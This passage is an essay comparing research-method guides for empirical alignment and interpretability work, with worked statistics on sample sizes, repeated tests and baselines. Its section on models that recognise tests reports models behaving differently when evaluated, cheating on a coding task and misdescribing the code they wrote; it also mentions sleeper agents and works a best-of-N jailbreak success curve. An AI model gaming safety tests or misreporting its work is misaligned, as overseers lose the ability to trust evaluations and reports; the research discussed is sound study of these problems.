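These formulas assume that the questions are independent. A model that writes 300 test questions may produce ten on each of 30 topics, and answers on the same topic tend to be similar. With m questions per topic and a correlation of r between answers on the same topic, n questions give only as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, 300 questions are equivalent to about 55, and the margin of error for a rate of 50 per cent grows from 6 percentage points to 13. Adding new topics reduces the margin more than adding questions on existing topics.

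### What repeated tries do to a result

Researchers often call a result significant at the 5 per cent level if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 per cent of the time. Someone who tests 20 ideas that all do nothing has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one significant result, if the tests are independent. A researcher can run 20 tests in an afternoon when each takes a few minutes, and few people record the ones that failed.

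One remedy is to require a stricter significance level for each test, such as 0.25 per cent for 20 tests. Another is to test the successful ideas again on new data. Suppose 10 out of 100 ideas work, and 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest pass a quick test. On average, 8 good ideas and 4.5 bad ones pass, so more than a third of the successes are false. After a second test with the same pass rates, 6.4 good ideas and 0.2 bad ones remain. The second test also loses some good ideas, which is a reason to make it larger than the first.

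Picking the best of many versions inflates its score too. If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and their errors are unrelated, the best score on a 300-question test will be about 55 per cent on average. The extra 5 points are luck and will not carry over to new questions.

#### Giving the baseline the same chance

A researcher who picks the best of 20 versions of a new method, but tries only one version of the baseline, gives the new method an advantage from luck. Testing both on new questions removes that advantage. But the 20 attempts may also have improved the method, and the same effort might have improved the baseline just as much. Testing on new questions doesn't correct for this unequal effort, because the improvement is real.

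The baseline therefore needs its own tuning, on the same questions and with comparable effort. Giving each method the same amount of the researcher's time is more informative than giving each the same number of attempts, which can be unfair because revising a prompt may take two minutes and training a model two hours. The number of attempts and the computing power used should still be reported. Nanda warns that beautiful methods often lose to very simple baselines, so it is better to make this comparison before publication.

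### Testing a promising result again

Suppose a researcher has tried several prompts on 100 questions, and one that tells the model to check the user's claim first has reduced agreement with mistaken users from 40 to 30 per cent. With separate samples the margin of error would be 13 points, and the researcher also picked the best prompt. They could test the result like this:

1. Rerun the experiment from a script that starts with the raw data, not from the notebook. This takes minutes and could end the investigation, so it comes first.
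2. Spend as long improving the old prompt as went into the new one, using the original questions.
3. Write down the prediction, for example that agreement with mistaken users will fall by at least 5 points and accuracy with correct users by no more than 2.
4. Draw a random sample of questions that played no part in choosing the prompts, and run every prompt on all of them.
5. Repeat the comparison with several wordings of the new instruction.
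6. Include a condition that tests a rival explanation. An equally long instruction to check the user's spelling would show whether any extra instruction makes the model more careful.

If the effect is smaller but still present, the researcher should report the second estimate, because they used the first to choose the prompt. If the effect disappears, the negative result may also be worth publishing. Nanda says he has received only positive feedback for publishing negative results in mechanistic interpretability.

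#### Why several wordings are necessary

More questions reduce the uncertainty about one prompt, but they don't show whether another prompt with the same meaning would work. Suppose the researcher writes five versions of the instruction, and agreement falls by 9, 7, 1 and 8 points with four of them and rises by 2 with the fifth. The average fall is 4.6 points. If the five are a fair sample of possible wordings, the 95 per cent range for the average effect runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 11. Someone who tested only the first version, on thousands of questions, would have been confident about a 9-point fall.

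Whether a result needs testing across several prompt wordings depends on the claim. A developer who will use one exact prompt only needs to know how well that prompt works. But a researcher who says that telling models to check claims reduces agreement needs the average over different wordings of that instruction, and should vary the wording of the old prompt too.

### From word probabilities to a hybrid model

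Venhoff and Arcuschin's project on reasoning models shows how a quick observation can lead to a much stronger test. In the stylised history by Google DeepMind, they began by comparing the probabilities that a reasoning model and its base model gave to each possible next word, at every point in the reasoning model's answers. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(w) × ln(P(w)/Q(w)),

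where P(w) is the reasoning model's probability for the word w, Q(w) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all words. It is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 50 per cent and the base model gives it 2 per cent, with the other words in the same proportions in both. The divergence is then 1.27. If the two probabilities were 90 and 88 per cent, it would be only 0.002.

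The few large divergences came mainly at sentence openings such as "Wait". For *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), the team also read 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, and noticed that reasoning models tried many approaches and went back to earlier steps.

These observations suggested that the base model lacked only a sense of when to use its skills. If so, it should do nearly as well as the reasoning model once it receives that timing. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* with a hybrid of the two models. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort about 430,000 sentences of reasoning into categories, such as backtracking or checking a result, and trained a steering vector for each category. While the base model writes, a classifier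 on the reasoning model's activations picks the category that should come next, and the program applies the matching vector.

The best result came from Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Venhoff and colleagues also ran three controls on this pair:

| Version | Correct answers | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
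| One general vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| Reasoning model | 86.4% | 100% |

The controls change how to interpret the 91 per cent. The general vector, trained to capture what reasoning answers have in common, such as writing in the first person, recovers more than half of the gap by itself. This supports the claim that the base model already had much of the ability, but not the claim about timing. Choosing the right category at the right moment added 6.6 points over choosing at random, or 33 problems out of 500. The margin of error for that difference is about 5 points, even without adjusting for the fact that both versions answered the same problems, so timing probably does help, but by much less than the main figure suggests.

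The result also varied widely between models. For the other four pairs, the hybrid recovered between 3.5 and 58 per cent of the gap on the same problems. On easier school mathematics, one pair's hybrid recovered 82 per cent, but the gap was only 2.2 points, so a score one point lower would have reduced the recovery to 36 per cent.

The hybrid's performance might also be explained by how the program selects words. It tries several steering strengths and keeps the word to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability, so the reasoning model influences the choice of words as well as the timing. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors carry too little information to dictate answers to hundreds of different problems, but that argument doesn't cover the selection of words. A further control could have the reasoning model choose among words that the base model generates without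 steering. If this did as well as the hybrid, the timing explanation would be in doubt.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour rely on a model acting the same way in ordinary use. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already cast doubt on this assumption, and newer models very often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

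Researchers can't avoid the problem by using cheaper open models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that a group called Neo Research had found Chinese models going from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. Quick tests are probably the easiest for models to detect, because a short message with no history and one pointed question looks little like ordinary use. A message that states an obvious mistake and then asks a question that depends on it may immediately reveal the purpose of the test.

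#### Suspicion and its effect are different things

A model can suspect a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic gave 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts a high score for test awareness, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. A high score means a judge model linked the awareness to a specific choice, but it doesn't show whether that choice was better or worse than the one the tested model would otherwise have made. A researcher would need to know that to correct the result.

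A quick test can make a model look safer than it is, but it can also make the model look less safe if the model misunderstands what the test is about. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

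A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 found a large effect in the more familiar direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The line also hints at the objective, which may be why it had an effect when OpenAI's plain statement did not, though the models and tasks differed too. Peralice calls the result very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and used a line that had seemed especially revealing in earlier work.

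According to peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the tempting environments in a larger benchmark, but did cheat on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws. Testing only the artificial environments would have given too favourable an impression of the model. When a grader marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. But the code contained different numbers from the ones the model had described.

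#### Checking for the effect in a quick test

A researcher can check whether a test's apparent purpose affects the result by running each question in three versions: unchanged, with a line that gives the true purpose of the test, and with a line that gives a false one. If the model's rate of agreement differs greatly between these versions, the original result probably depends on the apparent purpose. This method is better than comparing answers that mention a test with answers that don't, because the most artificial questions may also contain the most obvious mistakes, and the model could disagree more often on those questions for either reason.

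If the rate doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the extra line may make no difference to a model that already suspects a test in nearly every run. The researcher can make the questions less like a test, for example by putting the user's mistake in the middle of a letter that the model has to edit. Suppose the model lets 15 per cent of mistakes pass in the short questions and 35 per cent in the letters. It may be more careful when it recognises a test, or it may overlook mistakes in a longer text. To find out which, the researcher can give the model the same letters and ask it to list any factual errors. If it finds nearly all of them, neither a lack of knowledge nor the length of the letters explains the missed mistakes. The model could still have treated editing as a request to leave the facts alone, so a final version should ask it to edit the letter and correct any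 mistakes.

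## What the guides agree on, where they conflict and what they leave out

The table compares the six main guides. For Nanda, it covers the first two posts of his sequence.

| Guide | Intended reader | First thing to try | Time limit | Toy problems | Failed experiments | Sets aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt (2018) | Anyone with a project that has several uncertain parts | A quick check of each part, most informative first | None | Simplified cases can suggest or rule out approaches | Teach little unless one finds out why | When to build tools |
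| Chan (2022–23) | Newcomers with many ideas and few experiments | The quickest test that could sink the project | None, but as soon as possible | Recommends them, with a later warning | Reveal gaps in one's understanding | Reluctance to form detailed explanations |
| Perez's tips (2024) | Collaborators on language-model experiments, especially new ones | 10 to 100 messages in a chat window | About 16 hours for frequent runs | No advice | A win if one learns from them | Interpretability and choice of project |
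| Hughes and Perez (2025) | People starting a programme such as MATS | A quick test in a notebook | None | No advice | No advice | Nothing explicitly |
| Nanda (2025) | Interpretability researchers, especially junior ones | Many fast exploratory experiments | None, but daily and weekly reviews | No advice | Normal, and worth publishing | Coding, reading papers and technical concepts |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Interpretability researchers who want advanced AI to go well | Prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought | Two weeks per direction, with one extension | Demands a stronger case for them | A reason to change the approach | Which research areas to choose |

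### Shared advice and shared sources

All six guides recommend finding out early whether an idea can work, and most judge an experiment by how quickly it provides information. Steinhardt orders tasks by information per unit of time. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda tells researchers to ask often whether they are learning fast enough, and to change something if they have learned nothing recently. Google DeepMind favours methods that are quick to try for the same reason. Chan tries to get as quickly as possible to a point where the idea could fail, and Hughes and Perez recommend notebooks because they give answers sooner. They also suggest asking whether one has already de-risked an idea enough, since quick tests can become a way of putting off the main experiment.

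The guides also agree on trying simple methods before complex ones. Chan suggested testing a new form of debate with a prompted model before fine-tuning one. Perez later turned this order into a fixed sequence, and Google DeepMind turned it into the principle of method minimalism.

This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent recommendations would be, because the guides share authors and sources. Google DeepMind's team thanks Steinhardt and Chan for making its points earlier. Chan described his message as the prevailing wisdom among many machine-learning practitioners.

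Suppose experienced researchers are twice as likely to recommend a practice if it works as if it doesn't. Six independent recommendations would multiply the odds that it works by 2⁶, or 64. If five of the six had merely repeated the first, the odds would only double. The true multiplier is probably in between, because the later authors also tried the advice in their own work and could have dropped it.

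The rule for ordering independent steps has better support because it is mathematically proven, but the proof doesn't show whether a researcher's estimates are good enough to apply the rule.

### What a failed experiment teaches

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez calls every experiment a win because the goal is to learn about the problem. He thinks people who hope each experiment will succeed will find it harder to cope with the many that fail. Steinhardt thinks a failure teaches little by itself, because it may rule out only one of many ways to carry out an idea. Chan was more willing than Steinhardt to learn from a failure, and wished he had treated his difficulty implementing tree-structured networks as evidence against them.

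The conflict is partly about what counts as learning, which can be measured in bits. If the chance that something is true is q, the uncertainty about it is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This is 1 bit at 50 per cent and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being sound, and an unsound idea never works. If one in ten implementations of a sound idea works, a single attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time. On average, it reduces the uncertainty about the idea by

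H(0.05) − 0.5 × H(0.1) = 0.05 bits.

If eight in ten implementations work, the reduction is H(0.4) − 0.5 × H(0.8), or 0.61 bits. Researchers learn something from both experiments, as Perez says, but the first would have to be about twelve times as fast to provide as much information per hour as the second.

Researchers learn much more from a failed attempt if they find out why it failed. In this example, a researcher who could always tell whether the idea or its implementation was at fault would gain the full bit from one attempt. Perez also expects good collaborators to diagnose failures, so in practice his advice is closer to Steinhardt's than one would guess from the slogan. The slogan is still useful for morale, but researchers should not count each unexplained failure as a win.

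Google DeepMind's two-week limit also conflicts with Steinhardt's advice. The team drops a direction that shows no signs of success in that time, while Steinhardt doesn't consider an idea ruled out until he has a solid argument against it. A researcher can follow both by stopping work on an idea without concluding that it is wrong. A later reader can learn much more from a note such as "stopped after three implementations, cause of failure unknown" than from "did not work".

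Steinhardt and Nanda also differ on publishing negative results. Nanda encourages it. Steinhardt is less in favour of it than most people he knows, unless the researcher has some insight into why the experiment failed. His objection is strongest when someone has tried a broad idea in only one way. A negative result about a specific, widely used tool can be useful even without an explanation. For example, Google DeepMind's team decided to spend less time on sparse autoencoders partly because sparse-autoencoder classifiers gave disappointing results on new kinds of data.

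### Toy problems and real models

Chan recommends toy examples because realistic experiments have many details that are irrelevant to the main idea but can still spoil the result. He looks for the smallest case that would show his insight is correct. Scott Emmons, a reader whose warning Chan added to his post, agreed that toy examples help clarify concepts, but advised spending almost no time on them for empirical ideas, such as a better neural network design. He thought many methods in reinforcement-learning papers did not really work because researchers had tested them only on toy problems or had left out their failures on harder ones.

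Emmons still wanted experiments to be simple, for example by prompting an existing large model instead of fine-tuning one. But he considered an experiment a toy if it replaced the large model with a tiny or hard-coded one. He also recommended testing an empirical idea on tasks as varied and complex as possible, which takes longer than one quick test.

Google DeepMind's team takes a position between the two. It doesn't recommend exploring with toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, or models with artificially trained behaviour, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't occur in advanced models. It accepts such projects if they have a convincing goal and proxy task. In one project it praises, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. Because the setting was artificial, the researchers who trained the model knew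 the right answer.

The right advice depends on what the researcher would conclude from each result. A toy problem is a good test of a component such as Chan's Bayesian approximation, which had to handle simple cases before hard ones. A tiny model is fine for finding bugs. But if the researcher wants to claim that a method improves realistic systems, Emmons is right that the first serious test should use a realistic system.

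The boundary between a simple experiment and a toy one also shifts as models improve. Chan's example of a convenient existing model was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released shortly before he wrote. It is much weaker than the models now in use. The advice to use a real model therefore has to mean a recent one, at least for studying behaviour that depends on ability.

### How much to read first

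Perez thinks reading papers is generally not very important, because a researcher can usually learn more by running experiments. He makes exceptions for the start of a new project, for a very relevant paper that comes out during one, and for areas with a lot of useful earlier work. He usually reads only the title, abstract and first figure of a loosely related paper, but he reads a directly related one from start to finish, sometimes including the appendix.

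In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez recalled that he used to spend a month reading and thinking before choosing a project. He began reading less after deciding that much of the literature had little to do with alignment, then took a more moderate view after working on adversarial robustness, where he found many relevant papers. He now does a little reading before entering a new area, and if he finds nothing relevant in a day, he thinks experiments will be much more useful.

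Nanda considers it more important to know how a project fits into the literature. For a first project or two, he recommends reading a few key papers and relying on a mentor for the rest, since deep knowledge of a field is easier to build after some practical experience. He uses AI research tools to survey unfamiliar areas. When reading a paper, he suggests looking for the experiments its main claims depend on and asking how one might have thought of them. Chan is warier of papers' claims but recommends checking them rather than ignoring them. Steinhardt's essay and Google DeepMind's post give no advice on how much to read.

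The disagreement is small once Perez's exceptions are included. His first exception, for new projects, always applies to newcomers. An afternoon of reading might have saved Chan most of the month he spent on tree-structured networks. A reader who remembers only that Perez considers papers unimportant could repeat Chan's mistake.

### Choosing a project

Perez's tips begin once someone has chosen a question. He described two approaches to choosing one in the interview with Henry Sleight, who was working with him as a research fellow, and Mikita Balesni, who tests models for scheming at Apollo Research. In a top-down project, the researcher starts from a problem and looks for a way to make progress on it. In a bottom-up project, the researcher starts from a technique that seems to work or a result that looks interesting, and works out what it is good for along the way.

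Many projects combine the two. Perez chose adversarial robustness from the top down because he expected people would soon be able to do serious harm by getting past models' safety training. He chose between possible defences largely by seeing which ones worked.

His bottom-up projects often begin with a few messages to a model. He once woke up with an idea for a question that might show whether models can detect when they are being trained or tested. He had not ranked this topic as the most important in alignment, but he knew that other researchers cared about it. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and why they might matter, then uses colleagues' comments to decide whether to continue. He thinks this works because people have long discussed many areas of alignment without turning the ideas into experiments. The approach works best just after a new generation of models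 appears, when few people have explored what the models can do.

When planning a project, Perez writes two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He finds that the most relevant criticism at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded. He dislikes projects in which each experiment takes more than a day, and considers a month of preparation before the first result a red flag. He makes exceptions for very good ideas, and thinks the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback may have been one.

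#### When to switch

One of Perez's side projects, which took up a fifth of his time, shows why he values speed so highly. He was paying a company, Surge, to write questions that test models for undesirable traits, such as seeking power. Each round took about a week, and explaining the task to the writers was harder than he had expected. One weekend he had a language model write the questions instead, and by the end of it he had a working method that could produce hundreds of evaluations. The results were so promising that he stopped his main project.

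Perez thinks a common trap is a project that makes some progress but never produces a clear success. Continuing such a project always seems useful, so he compares it with the best alternative instead of asking whether it is still worthwhile. His comparison differs from Google DeepMind's time limit because a project can show signs of success and still be worth dropping for a better one.

However, he advises junior researchers against running two projects at once. He estimates that the first 20 hours a week on a project go into meetings, reading and keeping track of the work. A new researcher working 40 hours a week would therefore have 20 productive hours with one project, but almost none if they split their time equally between two. They can still learn about alternatives by talking to people, and pause the current project for a week to test a promising one.

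#### The objection to Perez's method

A commenter on the interview thought Perez was a poor model for choosing projects, but said they weren't judging his research in general. They summarised his method as starting with whatever seems quick and easy and paying attention to what other people are talking about. They expected this to produce papers that attract attention but make almost no difference, because somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway.

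Perez replied that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He agreed that his approach was controversial in parts of the alignment community and wrong for anyone who considers the existing agendas unpromising. But he thought some agendas were good and had too few people working on them, so a fast researcher could double the amount of good work on one of them. He suspected the underlying disagreement was about whether alignment lacks ideas or people to carry them out.

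A simple model makes that disagreement more precise. A project's expected contribution is roughly

value if it succeeds × chance of success × chance that nobody else would do it.

Suppose a successful project is worth 10 units. A popular, easy project with an 80 per cent chance of success contributes 0.8 units on average if there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody else would do it. An unusual project that nobody else would attempt contributes as much with only an 8 per cent chance of success. If the chance that nobody else would do the popular project is 50 per cent, it contributes 4 units. Perez and the commenter could therefore agree on each project's chance of success and still choose differently, if they disagreed about whether someone else would do the popular one. This calculation leaves out the benefit of getting a result sooner, which supports Perez's position.

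Google DeepMind offers some help with the last factor. Its team also recommends studying new models early, but prefers to follow up on discoveries that are obscure or tedious to reproduce, because many other people will pursue those that have attracted wide attention. For focused projects, the team wants researchers to explain from the start how the work could help advanced AI go well. Perez is willing to develop this explanation while running experiments.

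Perez himself thought the purely bottom-up approach would probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor sets the direction or gives feedback on it. It also helps less when the uncertainty is about what would be worth demonstrating. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kind of model to build before the work on sleeper agents, which are models with hidden bad behaviour that safety training may fail to remove. Perez gives that week part of the credit for the final choice. The example supports the commenter's view that good projects sometimes need more thought before the first experiment.

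The other guides only partly cover how to choose a project. Nanda suggests that newcomers take a problem from a mentor or a published research agenda, or extend an existing paper, because judging problems well takes experience. Google DeepMind discusses promising research areas in a companion post. Anyone using the guides as a course therefore needs another source on what to work on. MAIA recognises this and asks its students to consider which problems are tractable, neglected or likely to have a high impact, as well as teaching them to run experiments quickly.

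### The evidence behind the advice

The authors support their advice mainly with personal experience, and most of them say so. Perez calls his tips a reasonable default and says that researchers can succeed in other ways. Nanda warns that his own experience strongly influenced his posts. Chan wrote his guide in about three hours and was confident only that it pointed in the right direction. The Google DeepMind team uses the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its leading example but says the real reason for its beliefs is what it has learned from many projects.

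Steinhardt's move from a year of little progress to a project every four months is the closest thing to a measurement. Chance may have contributed, along with the other changes he acknowledged, because people are most likely to try a new approach after an unusually bad period. A researcher who finishes projects at random times, at a steady average of one every four months, has a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of finishing none in a given year. After such a year, they would probably do better the next, whatever they changed.

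Google DeepMind's comparison with its own earlier work has a similar weakness. The team thinks its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders would have gone faster if it had measured progress on concrete tasks. But it also says newer models behave in more interesting ways, which gave researchers better tasks to work on. Some of the later success may come from the newer models.

Researchers' experience will also tend to make quick tests look more reliable than they are, even if everyone reports it honestly. Someone who abandons a good idea after a day usually never finds out that it was good, while someone who wastes months on a bad idea knows about it and can warn others.

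A controlled trial would be possible. Suppose a training programme randomly assigned some participants to follow Steinhardt's method, and that this doubled the number of projects they finished in four months from one to two, as he expected for readers who did not already work this way. With an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level, the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is about

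(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 2) / (2 − 1)² = 24.

Detecting an improvement of 25 per cent would take about 280 people in each group. But the number of finished projects is a poor measure of useful research, and many participants would already know the advice. A trial could test the claim of a large effect on speed much more easily than the claim that quick experiments lead to better science.

### Error rates and statistics

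None of the six guides reports how often a quick test rejects a good idea or passes a bad one, although whether a test saves time depends on both rates. Steinhardt comes closest by reasoning with explicit probabilities, but he says he made up the numbers.

The guides contain some statistical advice. Perez gives minimum sample sizes and explains how to check whether a model does better than chance. Nanda asks for random samples, strong baselines and statistical robustness. Hughes and Perez warn against changing too many things at once, and Google DeepMind warns against fitting a method too closely to a small sample. None of these texts explains how to calculate a margin of error or correct for repeated attempts.

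Perez is more precise about scores from preference models, which estimate how much people would like an answer. He warns that such a score means little by itself, because the training compares only answers to the same prompt. He suggests scoring a standard refusal to that prompt as well. If the answer scores a and the refusal scores b, the estimated probability that people would prefer the answer is

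1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))).

An answer that scores 2 has a 73 per cent chance of being better than a refusal that scores 1, but only a 27 per cent chance of being better than one that scores 3. Someone who compared raw scores across prompts would miss this. The same mistake would distort a best-of-N experiment that pooled answers to several prompts and kept those with the highest scores.

### Whether a simple method will last

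A method that works on today's models may fail on later ones, and most of the guides barely cover this. Google DeepMind's team discusses it in the most detail because it cares mainly about future systems. The team expects the first truly dangerous AI systems to resemble current language models, and thinks studying the most advanced models is a sensible strategy even if that expectation is wrong. It advises researchers to ask regularly how success on a proxy task could differ from success at the real goal, and to test their methods on different data.

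People may not be able to judge the answers of an AI system much more capable than they are. To imitate this problem now, the team also says, researchers can show a model's answers only to a weaker model and agree not to read them themselves. Where current models are too poor a substitute for future ones, the team usually prefers to wait. For example, it considers detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words extremely important, but is too unsure what such models will look like to study the problem productively yet.

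Perez's advice on plotting can also help with prediction. He recommends logarithmic axes for quantities such as model size, computing power and loss, because a power law then appears as a straight line that researchers can extend. They also need to plot the right quantity. In a study of best-of-N jailbreaking, which repeatedly varies a harmful request until a model complies, he and his colleagues found a power law only after plotting the negative logarithm of the success rate.

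Suppose an attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time with 10 attempts, 32 per cent with 100 and 56 per cent with 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are about 2.30, 1.15 and 0.58, so each tenfold increase in attempts halves the value. If the pattern continues, the value for 10,000 attempts will be 0.29, which is a success rate of 75 per cent. A researcher could look for a similar trend across model sizes, but couldn't use a trend within one family of models to predict a new ability, such as recognising a test, that changes how the models respond.

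A more direct check is to develop a method on older models and then try it on newer ones without adjusting it. Suppose a probe for detecting mistaken users is retrained on each model by the same fixed procedure. If it is right 90 per cent of the time on the model used to develop it, 88 per cent on the next generation and 70 per cent on the one after that, the researcher has a reason to doubt it before the next release. Even a steady 90 per cent would not guarantee that the probe would keep working on later models. Reading the chain of thought, one of the first methods Google DeepMind recommends, could also become less useful if future models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.
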